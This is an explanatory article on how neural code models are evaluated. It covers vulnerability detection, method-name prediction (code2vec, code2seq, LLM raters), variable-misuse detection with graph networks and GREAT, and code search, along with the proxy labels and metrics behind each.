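# How Neural Code Models Are Tested: Vulnerability Detection, Method-Name Prediction, Variable Misuse and Code Search

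## What neural code models are and how the four tests work

A neural code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts a label for it, such as "vulnerable", or a short text, such as a name. Compilers and bug finders also analyse code, but they apply exact logical rules. No set of rules can answer every interesting question about every program, and some of the best clues in code fit no rule. For example, a person can guess a lot about a variable from the name `count`, which a type checker doesn't use. Pradel and Chandra (2020) argued in *Neural Software Analysis* that learning suits questions where the evidence is vague in this way and only a developer can judge whether an answer is right, provided that several thousand examples exist to learn from.

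Researchers have long tested these models on four tasks: guessing a function's name from its body, finding a wrongly used variable, matching a plain-language query to code, and spotting security flaws. One small C function can illustrate all four.

```c
void copy_first(char *dst, char *src, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] = src[i];
}
```

It copies `n` characters, one by one, from the memory that `src` points to into the memory that `dst` points to.

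### How code reaches the model

A neural network computes with numbers, so its designer has to decide how to turn the text of `copy_first` into numbers. Pradel and Chandra call this perhaps the most important design decision.

The simplest way to represent code for a model is as a sequence of tokens. A token is the smallest unit of code that the model reads, such as a keyword (`for`), a name (`src`) or an operator (`=`). Compilers also split programs into tokens, using fixed rules. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `x+1`, which always yields three tokens however the programmer spaces it. The line `dst[i] = src[i];` yields ten. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until tokens with similar uses, such as `len` and `size`, have similar embeddings.

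Names are hard for these models to handle because programmers make up new ones all the time. A few thousand projects can contain millions of names, and a model with a fixed vocabulary has no embedding for a name outside it. Many models therefore split compound names into subtokens, so that `copy_first` becomes "copy" and "first", which are both common words.

A flat sequence also leaves out the syntax tree, which a parser can build from the tokens. In the tree for `copy_first`, the function is at the root, the loop is below it, the assignment is below the loop, and names and literals such as `dst` and `0` are at the leaves. *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018) feeds a neural network paths through this tree. One such path goes up from `dst` to the assignment and down to `src`. The network learns an embedding for the path and for each of the two names at its ends.

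Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, started with the syntax tree and added edges to show how data flows. Some of these edges link each use of a variable to the places where the program may last have written to it. The `i` in `src[i]`, for instance, would have edges to `i = 0` and `i++`. The network passes information along the edges, so a change to a variable on one line can affect the numbers that represent it much further down. This takes more computation and, as Pradel and Chandra point out, makes a model harder to move from one programming language to another. *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025) finds that tokens do best on local meaning, trees on syntax, and graphs on relationships across a program.

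Large language models, the general text predictors behind chatbots, process code like any other text. Their tokenizers ignore grammar and form tokens by merging characters that often occur together in a large body of writing. In an example from Li and colleagues, the tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. If a space is added after the dot, which doesn't change what the program does, the tokenizer instead separates the dot from the whole word `factorial`.

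### Training and scoring

Training needs labelled examples, which have the right answer attached. The network makes a prediction, an algorithm measures how far it is from the answer and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the gap, and the cycle repeats over the whole collection. Labelled examples are scarce but unlabelled code is abundant, so many models start with unlabelled code, in a stage called pre-training. In *CodeBERT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) hid 15% of the tokens in functions and their descriptions and trained a network to fill the gaps. If `src` were hidden in the last line of `copy_first`, for example, the network would have to recover it from everything around it. They also trained the network to pick out tokens that a simpler program had replaced with plausible substitutes. Neither exercise needs labelling by hand, because the original text already contains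 the answers. In the next stage, fine-tuning, the same network continues training on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task.

To find out whether a model has learned anything general, researchers split the labelled data into three sets. They train the model on the training set, compare versions and choose settings on the validation set, and keep the test set back until the end. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) divides its data 80-10-10. The split works only if the test functions are new to the model. If one copy of `copy_first` is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can get it right from memory, which makes the score too high. This is called data leakage.

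Now suppose that a test set for vulnerability detection holds 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, and that a model flags 60, of which 30 really are vulnerable. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 30/60 = 0.5. Recall, the share of real cases caught, is 30/50 = 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.55

Accuracy would be misleading here. The model gives the right answer for 950 of the 1,000 functions, but so does a model that never flags anything. The F1 score of a model that flags nothing is 0. On this test set, a model that flags all 1,000 functions also has a low F1, below 0.1, despite its perfect recall. But on a test set where half the functions are vulnerable, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 score means little unless one knows how common the flaws were. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*,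 Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) also object that F1 combines missed flaws and false alarms into a single penalty, whereas a developer who scans real software, nearly all of it harmless, suffers mostly from false alarms.

Name prediction tests apply the same arithmetic to subtokens. A model that answers `copy` where the programmer wrote `copy_first` has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Code search tests usually record how high the right function ranks in the results.

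### One function, four tasks

In the name-prediction test, the model gets the body of `copy_first` without its name and has to supply the name. Alon and colleagues had in mind a tool that warns programmers when a function's name does not match what the function does.

Variable misuse means using the wrong variable, such as `dst` instead of `src` in the last line, which would then read `dst[i] = dst[i];`. The loop would copy `dst` onto itself. The compiler would raise no error, because the two variables have the same type, but a programmer would see the mistake. Allamanis and colleagues, who introduced the task, blank out one use of a variable and have the model choose among all the variables that would compile there, in this case only `dst` and `src`. In later versions, the model must also find the faulty spot.

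In code search, the model is given a sentence such as "copy the first n characters of one buffer into another" and has to find the matching function, here `copy_first`, in a large collection. Keyword matching helps, but a good answer can be worded very differently from the query. Husain and colleagues give the example of the query "read JSON data" and the function `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream`, which share only the word "JSON".

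In vulnerability detection, a model must decide whether a function such as `copy_first` is safe. `copy_first` never compares `n` with the size of `dst`, so if `dst` has room for 16 characters and `n` is 100, the loop writes 84 characters over whatever is next in memory. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers copies made without checking that the data will fit, which can crash a program or let an attacker run their own code. But the same entry recommends copying functions that take a length, and `copy_first` takes one. Whether it is vulnerable depends on its callers. If every caller checks `n` beforehand, nothing goes wrong, but if one passes on a number straight from a network message, an attacker controls the overflow. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) gives the usual form of the test as "Given a function, does it contain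 a security flaw?" and objects that the answer often depends on code outside the function.

### Labels that cost almost nothing

Neural code models could be tested on many other tasks, but these four became standard largely because labelled examples were already available. A network needs thousands of labelled examples and does better with millions, and Pradel and Chandra observe that the supply of labelled data partly determines which tasks researchers work on.

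Every function in a public repository already has a name chosen by its programmer, which can serve as the correct answer in method-name prediction. For variable misuse, a script can take working code and randomly swap one variable for another, so the bug's location and its fix are already known. For code search, the comment a programmer wrote above a function can stand in for a search query. For vulnerability detection, a dataset builder can take a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that fixes a security flaw and label the functions it changed "vulnerable" before the commit and "safe" after it.

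Each of these is a proxy label, a stand-in for the right answer. Husain and colleagues built what they call a "proxy dataset of lower quality" because expert labels were too expensive to collect at the scale training requires. A model that scores well has learned to predict the proxy, and how much it has learned about the task itself depends on how closely the proxy matches the right answer. Another programmer might have called the function `copy_chars`, and a model that suggested this would lose marks for a good name. A random variable swap may not resemble a mistake a person would make, and occasionally it causes no bug because both variables hold the same value. Comments go out of date, and the person who wrote the function usually wrote the comment too, in the same words, which someone searching for the function would not know.

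The commit label is the least reliable of the four because it can depend on where a programmer fixes the bug. Suppose a project discovers the overflow in `copy_first`. If a programmer fixes it there by adding a parameter for the size of `dst`, every caller has to pass the new argument. The commit then changes the callers too, and the labelling rule marks `copy_first` and all its callers as vulnerable. If the programmer instead checks `n` in the one caller that needs it, the rule marks that caller as vulnerable and `copy_first` as safe, so the same three lines of code get the opposite label. Ding and colleagues trace wrong labels to changes of this sort, and to fixes that include unrelated edits, even changes in spacing.

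### Why researchers began to study the models themselves

*Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (Rabin, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) covers all four tasks. One concern behind the study is that high scores may not carry over to real code, partly because of doubtful labels and partly because of repetition. Open-source code contains many copies and near copies, and a network with millions of adjustable parameters can memorize examples. This can give "a false sense of generalization", according to *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Alipour and colleagues, 2021).

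The other worry is that nobody can see why a model made a given prediction. A developer who calls `copy_first` unsafe can point to the missing check, and someone who finds the check elsewhere can prove them wrong. In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) contrast this kind of explanation with the output of a neural network, which is only a label and perhaps a probability. They consider the lack of explanation most serious in security work, where a developer who gets a warning without a reason has to redo the analysis.

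The two worries are hard to separate. If most functions with two `char *` parameters in a dataset happened to be labelled "vulnerable", a model could correctly flag `copy_first` from its parameters alone, but it would still flag the function after a programmer added the missing check. A pattern that goes with the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the task is called a spurious feature. Because the test score doesn't show whether a model relies on one, someone has to alter the program and see whether the prediction changes, or look inside the network.

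### Language models and coding agents

These tests were developed around models that received one function and returned one answer. By 2026 a general language model could attempt any of the four tasks from a written instruction without fine-tuning. Much of the practical work had also passed to coding agents, programs in which a language model searches files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the agent searches the project for a keyword, reads the matching lines, narrows the search and repeats.

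Benchmarks have moved in the same direction. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use a bug report or feature request, rather than a comment, to find the parts of a whole project that a programmer would have to change. The correct answers are the parts that the project's developers changed. These are still proxy labels, and they can still count a valid answer as wrong if the developers could have solved the problem somewhere else. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent an entire repository and the description of a known flaw, and requires it to trace the path from the point where outside input enters to the operation where the damage occurs. For `copy_first`, that would mean following `n` from the network message to the loop. Two reviewers checked each path by hand, and a third settled disagreements. The benchmark has 408 paths, compared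 with the roughly two million pairs that Husain and colleagues got from comments.

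## Method-name prediction

Method-name prediction means guessing a function's name from its body. The task's name comes from Java, the language used in most of this work, where every function belongs to a class and is called a method.

Allamanis, Barr and colleagues posed the problem in 2015 in *Suggesting Accurate Method and Class Names*. They argued that naming methods is harder than naming local variables, which tools could already do, because a good method name has to describe what the code does. Their neural network reached an F1 of 60% on method names when it could skip 80% of the methods. In *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code* (2016), Allamanis, Peng and Sutton described naming as "extreme summarization", or summing up a whole function in a few words. Their network wrote the name one word at a time and could copy words from the function's body.

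They trained a separate model for each project. When Alon and colleagues retrained the same network on thousands of projects at once, its F1 on a sample of 7,454 methods was 33.9%, compared with 59.5% for their own model, code2vec. They also argued that a network that can name methods should do well on other questions about code, such as whether a program is malware. *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models* gives a similar reason for the task's popularity, which is that researchers treat summarization as a measure of how well a model understands code, and method naming is an extreme form of summarization.

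In *Suggesting Natural Method Names to Check Name Consistencies*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues present a tool for catching misleading method names, the kind of tool Alon and colleagues had in mind. The tool generates a name from the method's body and compares it with the existing one.

### Scoring a name by its words

Few answers match the programmer's name exactly, so researchers score the subtokens and ignore capital letters. Suppose the programmer's name is `getUserName`:

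| Model's answer | Shared subtokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `getName` | get, name | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| `fetchUserName` | user, name | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| `retrieveLogin` | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `setUserName` | user, name | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The top three names could all be good names for the same method. `setUserName` would be a bad one, since programmers use "set" for storing a value and "get" for reading it, yet it scores as high as `fetchUserName` and far above `retrieveLogin`. Word order doesn't affect the score either. Alon and colleagues count `linesCount` as a perfect answer for `countLines`.

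Human judgement of the predicted names would have been preferable, but the test set held over 400,000 methods. Two automatic measures were rejected. Exact-match accuracy counts a nearly right name as wrong, and BLEU, a machine translation score that compares runs of consecutive words, tends to favour short and uninformative answers. Subtoken F1 became the usual measure, and papers normally multiply it by 100, so 58.4 means 0.584.

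### Three datasets, split by project

For code2vec, Alon and colleagues collected 10,072 Java projects from GitHub, shuffled all the files, and split them into sets of 14.2 million methods for training and about 415,000 each for validation and testing. Files from one project could therefore appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier because programmers reuse method names across a project and often copy whole methods between files.

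Later that year Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *code2seq*, kept each project whole. All of its methods go into the training set, the validation set or the test set. They used three datasets of different sizes:

| Dataset | Methods, approx. | Projects for training / validation / testing | Methods in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 700,000 | 9 / 1 / 1 | 56,165 |
| Java-med | 4 million | 800 / 100 / 100 | 411,751 |
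| Java-large | 16 million | 9,000 / 250 / 300 | 417,003 |

Java-small reuses the projects from the 2016 study, and the other two datasets come from the most-starred Java projects on GitHub. The typical method is six or seven lines long and has a three-subtoken name. Because the whole Java-small test set comes from one project, a score on it depends heavily on how that project's programmers name things.

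The F1 score of code2vec fell from 58.4 on the shuffled files to 42.7 on Java-large, while that of the newer code2seq fell from 66.6 to 59.2. Alon and colleagues think the split is the probable cause. The larger drop for code2vec is consistent with this, because it can only predict names it saw in training, and a shuffled split puts more of those names in the test set. But the two datasets also contain different projects, so the split may not explain the whole drop.

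### How code2vec chooses a name

code2vec works from the paths between the leaves of a method's syntax tree. For the statement `x = 7;`, Alon and colleagues write the path and its two ends as

⟨x, (NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr), 7⟩

The arrows show where the path goes up and where it goes down. code2vec leaves out very long paths and samples up to 200 paths from each method.

For the i-th path in a method, the network joins the embeddings of the starting leaf, the path and the ending leaf end to end:

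cᵢ = [start; path; end]

Each embedding has 128 numbers, so cᵢ has 384. The network then mixes the three parts by multiplying cᵢ by a matrix W, whose entries it learns in training, and applying the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1:

c̃ᵢ = tanh(W cᵢ)

The result has 128 numbers again. Some paths matter more than others, and the network has to work out how much weight each one gets. It learns a further list of 128 numbers, the attention vector a, and takes its dot product with each c̃ᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It turns these scores into weights:

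αᵢ = exp(c̃ᵢ · a) / Σⱼ exp(c̃ⱼ · a)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. This operation is called softmax. If a method had only three paths, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then adds up the paths in proportion to their weights, which gives a single list of 128 numbers for the whole method, the code vector:

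v = Σᵢ αᵢ c̃ᵢ

Finally, the network compares v with an embedding t(y) for every method name y in its training data and applies softmax again:

q(y) = exp(v · t(y)) / Σ exp(v · t(y′)), where the sum runs over all known names y′

The network predicts the name with the highest probability q(y). Training adjusts the embeddings, W and a together to reduce −log q(y), where y is the name the programmer chose. This loss falls to 0 as q(y) approaches 1.

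In one example from the paper, a method loops over a list called `elements` and returns `true` if any element equals a target. code2vec correctly predicted the name `contains`. The path with the largest weight, 0.23, ran from `elements` through the loop and the `if` statement to the value `true`, which is close to how a programmer would explain the name. Another method copies an array backwards, and code2vec gave `reverseArray` a probability of 77%, although "reverse" appears nowhere in the body.

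The weights help. F1 fell from 58.4 to 49.4 when the network gave all paths equal weight, and to 38.5 when it used only a single path. The leaves, which are the names at the ends of the paths, matter even more. The trained model scored 40.6 when given only the leaves and 12.3 when given only the paths. Rabin and colleagues cut a method called `onCreate` down to little more than a call to another `onCreate`, and code2vec's prediction did not change.

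### What code2seq changes

code2vec treats every path, every leaf and every method name as one indivisible item. `newArray` and `oldArray` therefore have unrelated embeddings to begin with, and two paths that differ at a single point in the tree have nothing in common. The model can't produce a name it hasn't seen. Given a method called `findUserInfoByUserIdAndKey`, Alon and colleagues report, it would usually manage only something like `findUserInfo`. They accepted this for the sake of speed: code2vec names about 1,000 methods per second, whereas a rival that wrote names word by word managed about five.

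code2seq breaks all three into pieces. It reads a path one tree node at a time, using an LSTM, a kind of network that moves along a sequence and carries a running summary with it. One LSTM reads the path forwards and another backwards, and the model joins their final summaries:

path = [h→; h←]

There are at most 364 kinds of node symbol, so the model can represent any path, including one that never occurred in training. It represents a leaf by adding up the embeddings of its subtokens, so that `newArray` and `oldArray` share the part that comes from "array". As in code2vec, it then combines the path with its two ends:

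zᵢ = tanh(W [path; start; end])

The larger change is in how the model produces the name. It starts from the average of all k paths in the sample,

h₀ = (1/k) Σᵢ zᵢ

and writes one subtoken at a time. At step t, the LSTM that writes the name has a state hₜ, which depends on the subtokens written so far. The model uses this state to calculate a new set of weights for the paths, and so a new summary cₜ of the method:

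αᵗ = softmax(hₜ W₁ z)

cₜ = Σᵢ αᵢᵗ zᵢ

It then calculates a probability for every possible next subtoken yₜ:

p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, code) = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₃ [cₜ; hₜ]))

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices, and the probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities at each step. A model that has learned "copy" from one method and "first" from another can generate `copyFirst` even if the two never appeared together in its training data.

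Alon and colleagues retrained several older models on the same three datasets. F1 scores were as follows:

| Model | Java-small | Java-med | Java-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 18.6 | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Transformer, reading subtokens in order | 31.4 | 41.2 | 48.1 |
| LSTM, reading subtokens in order | 35.2 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| code2seq | 43.0 | 53.2 | 59.2 |

The Transformer is the design behind today's language models, but here it was not pre-trained. The LSTM does not use syntax trees, yet it beats code2vec by 12 to 17 points on every dataset. The same LSTM scored about 10 points lower when it read whole tokens instead of subtokens. On Java-med, removing the tree nodes from code2seq lowered its score by 4.7 points, removing the subtokens lowered it by 12.7, and making it choose the whole name in one step lowered it by 17.1. Tree structure helps, but most of code2seq's lead over code2vec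 seems to come from splitting names into words.

Rabin and colleagues also trained code2vec on Java-large and got an F1 of only 37.65, against 59.19 for code2seq. Two groups' scores for code2vec on this dataset therefore differ by five points, which is more than code2seq's four-point lead over the LSTM. Small differences in these tables are not very reliable, though the gap between code2vec and code2seq is wide with either code2vec score.

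Some predictions lose points without really being mistakes. The code2seq paper shows a method that draws random prime numbers for an RSA encryption key until one meets certain conditions. The programmer had named it `chooseRandomPrime`, and code2seq predicted `generatePrimeNumber`, which scores 0.33 because only the word "prime" matches. All three predicted words also appear in the method's error message, "unable to generate prime number".

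### What the embeddings failed to do elsewhere

If naming a method requires understanding code, what a network learns from it should be useful for other tasks. Alon and colleagues found encouraging signs that it was. Adding the embeddings of the names `equals` and `toLowerCase` gives a vector closest to the embedding of `equalsIgnoreCase`, and the embeddings also capture the analogy that "receive" is to "send" as "download" is to "upload".

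In *Assessing the Generalizability of code2vec Token Embeddings* (2019), Kang, Bissyandé and Lo tested whether code2vec's embeddings are useful beyond method-name prediction. They plugged the embeddings for 1.3 million tokens into existing systems for three other tasks: writing a comment for a method, identifying who wrote a piece of code, and finding copied code. For comparison, they ran each system with embeddings from GloVe, a simple method that treats code as plain text and counts which tokens occur near each other, and with neither set of embeddings. code2vec's embeddings did not consistently improve results on any of the tasks.

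On comment writing, code2vec's embeddings beat random ones in two of the four set-ups that Kang and colleagues tried, with BLEU scores of 29.9 against 28.1 and 31.0 against 26.7. But the best system started from random embeddings and scored 33.5, while the same system with code2vec's embeddings scored 29.3. They tested only the embeddings of single tokens, so their results do not show whether the code vector for a whole method would transfer better.

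One likely weakness is the dependence on variable names. Alon and colleagues acknowledged that they trained code2vec on popular projects, where variables tend to have good names, and that its predictions get worse when the names are uninformative or misleading. Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*, found that even typos could cause wrong predictions, and that renaming a variable can change the prediction without changing what the code does. They obscured variable names during training, which forced the network to learn from the structure of the code. They then combined the embeddings of a class's methods into one embedding for the class and tested these on a new set of classification problems. The new embeddings no longer depended on variable names and reflected what the code does more accurately than the originals.

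Consistent with this result, a version of code2seq given no names, types or constants still scored 26.1 on Java-med, about half the full model's score. Code structure alone therefore carries a good part of the information. Variable names are a legitimate clue for naming methods, though, and a model that ignores them is less accurate on code with well-chosen names.

Code2vec's size may be another weakness. In a study of memorization that used deliberately wrong labels, Rabin and colleagues counted 368 million parameters in the version trained on Java-med, more than 100 for each method in the training set.

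### Language models and the trouble with the original names

In *Understanding before Naming! Enhancing LLM-based Method Name Prediction with Code Summarization*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had five language models name 50 Java and 50 Python functions from the CodeSearchNet Challenge data. Three of the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Six people with more than five years of software development experience rated every name from 1 to 5. They saw each function's code along with the programmer's original name and the five generated names in random order.

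| Source of the name | Java: F1 | Java: rating | Python: F1 | Python: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original programmer | – | 3.53 | – | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.6 | 4.37 | 28.0 | 4.13 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51.8 | 4.20 | 43.8 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 44.6 | 4.07 | 31.9 | 3.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | 38.1 | 3.70 | 34.2 | 3.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 38.9 | 4.18 | 32.7 | 3.82 |

The raters scored the original names lower than every model's names. They liked GPT-4o-mini's names best in both languages, though those names had the lowest F1 in Python. So a model can lose points for predicting a better name than the original.

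Liu and colleagues also checked, function by function, whether names with a higher F1 got better human ratings. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Depending on the model, the correlation between F1 and the ratings ranged from −0.03 to 0.40 in Java and from 0.01 to 0.31 in Python. BLEU and exact match correlated no better with the ratings.

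The low ratings of the original names need some caution. The models were prompted to be accurate, follow the language's conventions, balance brevity with detail and avoid vague words, and the raters judged names by almost the same criteria, which the programmers had not been given. The raters also saw each function by itself, whereas a programmer names a method for people who can see its class. `load` is vague on its own but may be clear inside a class called `UserSettings`. Neither point fixes the problem with F1, which treats the original name as the only right answer.

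As an alternative, the study had the five language models rate the names. DeepSeek-Reasoner came closest to the human raters, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.90 on the generated names. However, it favored its own names in Python, giving them the highest average, 4.10 against 3.80 for GPT-4o-mini's, while the human raters preferred GPT-4o-mini's.

Liu and colleagues then used the model raters to test whether a model names a method better if it first writes a one-sentence summary and works from that. Ratings improved for four of the five models, but GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly, from 4.02 to 3.94 in Java. A summary can introduce errors. One model described a method that loads and returns a class as "a getter method for a class loader" and named it `getClassLoader`. Working directly from the code, it had chosen the more accurate `loadOrGetClass`.

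Other recent work also tests models on analysing names. *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names* (2025) had four language models label the grammar of method names in scientific software, for instance as a verb followed by a noun. All four agreed on only 18.8% of 496 methods. Some, for example, labelled plural nouns as singular.

Method naming is still an active subject, and Qian and Liu (2025) survey its datasets, metrics and open problems. With code2vec and code2seq, researchers originally used name prediction as a convenient way to test whether a network could learn to represent code at all. Researchers now mostly want the good names themselves, for example for automatically generated unit tests. Subtoken F1 against the original name has become hard to defend as a test of what a model understands, since human raters now prefer the models' names to the originals.

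## Variable misuse: finding the wrongly used variable

Variable misuse has a clearer answer than method naming, because a method can have several good names, while usually only one variable is right at a given point in a program. A tool that reliably found misused variables would save programmers considerable trouble.

Allamanis and colleagues found a real case in RavenDB, an open-source database. Slightly simplified, the code was:

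```csharp
if (!IsValidBackup(backupFilename))
    output("Error: " + backupLocation + " doesn't look like a valid backup");
```

The program checks `backupFilename` but tells the user that `backupLocation` is bad. Both variables hold text, so the compiler accepts either. Programmers often make this mistake when they copy a line and forget to change a name in it. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) cites counts in which variable misuse makes up 13% to 15% of the bugs in a large collection of small fixes.

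### Filling a blank with a graph network

For the original, fill-in-the-blank version of the task, Allamanis and colleagues turned each file into a graph with a node for every token and for every inner part of the syntax tree, such as an assignment. Ten types of edge join the nodes, including these five:

| Edge | What it joins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Child | a part of the syntax tree to its own parts | the assignment to `src[i]` |
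| NextToken | a token to the one after it | `dst` to `[` |
| LastRead | a variable to where the program may last have read it | `i` in `dst[i]` to `i` in `i < n` |
| LastWrite | a variable to where the program may last have changed it | `i` in `dst[i]` to `i = 0` and `i++` |
| ComputedFrom | an assigned variable to those used to compute it | in `x = a + b`, `x` to `a` and `b` |

For example, other types link an argument to the name of the parameter it fills, or a return statement to its method. Every edge also has a reverse edge, which makes 20 types.

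Each node starts with a list of numbers, its state h, which combines the embeddings of the subtokens in its name with an embedding of its type. In every round, each node v receives a message from each neighbour u, adds the messages up and updates its state:

m(v) = Σ fₖ(h(u)), summed over all edges of type k from u to v

h′(v) = GRU(m(v), h(v))

Each edge type has its own learned matrix fₖ. The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a small network that learns how much of a node's old state to overwrite, and it gives the gated graph neural network its name. After one round a node's state reflects its direct neighbours, and after eight rounds it can reflect nodes eight edges away. Allamanis and colleagues used eight rounds because fewer gave worse results and more hardly helped.

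To choose a variable, the network needs to compare what the blank calls for with how each candidate behaves. Suppose the blank is in `dst[i] = ____[i];`. The network gets one node for the blank itself, joined to the graph by the edges that don't depend on the choice. It also gets one node for `src` and one for `dst`, each with the data-flow edges it would have if the programmer had written that variable there. After the eight rounds, the network scores each candidate v from the blank's state c and the candidate's state u(v):

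score(v) = W [c; u(v)]

W is another learned matrix, and the highest score wins. Training pushes the correct candidate's score above the others by a margin.

The data came from 29 C# projects with 2.9 million lines of code, and each blank had an average of 3.8 candidate variables. The graph network chose correctly 85.5% of the time in new files from projects it had trained on, and 78.2% of the time in projects it had never seen. A recurrent network that read only the tokens around the blank was correct 50.0% and 28.9% of the time. On familiar projects, the graph network's accuracy was 91.6% with two candidates and 77.5% with eight or more. Some errors were harmless because the chosen variable referred to the same object in memory as the correct one.

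Removing the names from the nodes lowered accuracy only from 85.5% to 84.3%, but keeping just the Child and NextToken edges lowered it to 55.3%. So the model depended mainly on the data-flow edges, whereas code2vec depended heavily on names when it predicted method names.

### Two pointers instead of many blanks

A programmer wants to know whether a function contains a bug, and where. To find out with a blank-filling model, one has to blank out each variable use in turn and raise an alarm wherever the model confidently picks a different variable from the one written. Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019) showed why this works badly in *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*.

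During training, the code around the blank is always correct, but in use the bug may be elsewhere in the function. For example, in the faulty line `dst[i] = dst[i];`, the second `dst` should be `src`. When the first `dst` is the blank, the model sees `____[i] = dst[i];`, and `src` becomes a sensible choice because the line seems to read from `dst`. The model would then flag the correct variable. To measure this effect, Vasic and colleagues planted a second bug away from the blank. Accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.2%, and from 88.6% to 80.2% in a harder version with the second bug close by.

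Checking every blank also means choosing how confident the model must be before it raises an alarm, and no setting worked well:

| Method | Correct functions passed as correct | Bugs located | Bugs located and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank by blank, alarms above 99% probability | 99.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Blank by blank, alarms above 30% | 81.1% | 44.2% | 39.7% |
| Blank by blank, no minimum | 42.2% | 64.6% | 55.8% |
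| Two pointers | 84.5% | 71.0% | 65.7% |

The last row shows the paper's own model, which reads the function once. The correct variable must already appear somewhere in the function, so the model can point to it instead of generating a name. A pointer is a set of probabilities, one for each token, that add up to 1. The location pointer points to the error, and the repair pointer points to a place where the right variable occurs. If the function has no error, the location pointer should point to a special extra token.

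An LSTM reads the function and produces a state hᵢ for each token, ending with hₙ, which summarizes the whole function. The model combines each state with that summary and computes the two pointers α and β:

Mᵢ = tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂hₙ)

αᵢ = softmax(a · Mᵢ), βᵢ = softmax(b · Mᵢ)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors a and b are learned, and each softmax runs over all the tokens. Training reduces the sum of two losses:

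L = −Σᵢ Loc[i] log αᵢ − Σᵢ Rep[i] log βᵢ

Loc[i] is 1 at the error (or at the special token) and 0 elsewhere. Rep[i] is 1 wherever the correct variable occurs. In the faulty `copy_first`, the correct variable, `src`, occurs only in the parameter list. If the location pointer gives the wrong `dst` a probability of 0.8 and the repair pointer gives `src` a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.9 ≈ 0.33. The loss is 0 when both probabilities are 1.

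Vasic and colleagues trained the model on Python functions, half of them intact and half with a randomly swapped variable, and tested it on another 12,218 functions in the same proportions. Python doesn't declare types, so they could not narrow the candidates by type as the C# study had, and each blank had about nine candidates.

### GREAT and the Py150-Great dataset

With eight rounds of message passing, information cannot reach a variable from a token nine edges away. A Transformer has no such limit, because each layer lets every token draw on every other token directly, but its input doesn't show which tokens the program's logic connects. *Global Relational Models of Source Code* (Hellendoorn, Maniatis and colleagues, 2020) kept the two pointers and combined both approaches.

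A Transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. How much token i draws on token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √N

N is the length of the lists. A softmax turns the scores eᵢⱼ into weights, and the token's new representation is the weighted sum of the values. Their model, the Graph Relational Embedding Attention Transformer or GREAT, adds one term:

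eᵢⱼ = (qᵢ + bᵢⱼ) · kⱼ / √N

The model computes the scalar bias bᵢⱼ from a learned embedding of the edge between i and j. If several edges join the two tokens, their biases add up. A LastWrite edge can therefore strengthen the link between a variable and the line that set it, while the model can still attend to every other token. Hellendoorn and colleagues moved each edge down to the tokens, so the model needs no nodes for the syntax tree. They also built "sandwich" models, which alternate layers of message passing with recurrent or Transformer layers.

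They built the dataset for these comparisons, Py150-Great, from 150,000 Python files on GitHub. After removing duplicate code, they took every top-level function that uses more than one variable and made up to three faulty versions of it, each with one randomly chosen variable use swapped for another variable. They added an intact copy for every faulty one, which gave about 2 million training samples and 755,000 test samples, half of them faulty. The public release differs somewhat in size. Rabin and colleagues later used these data and models in their token-removal experiments.

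All the models trained on functions of at most 250 tokens. The test also included longer ones:

| Model | Faulty or correct? (up to 250 tokens) | Located and repaired (up to 250) | Located and repaired (up to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 71.8% | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 67.7% | 63.0% |
| Gated graph network | 81.4% | 64.0% | 60.9% |
| Recurrent sandwich | 82.5% | 75.8% | 73.8% |
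| Transformer sandwich | 81.1% | 74.5% | 71.4% |
| GREAT | 80.1% | 76.4% | 73.1% |

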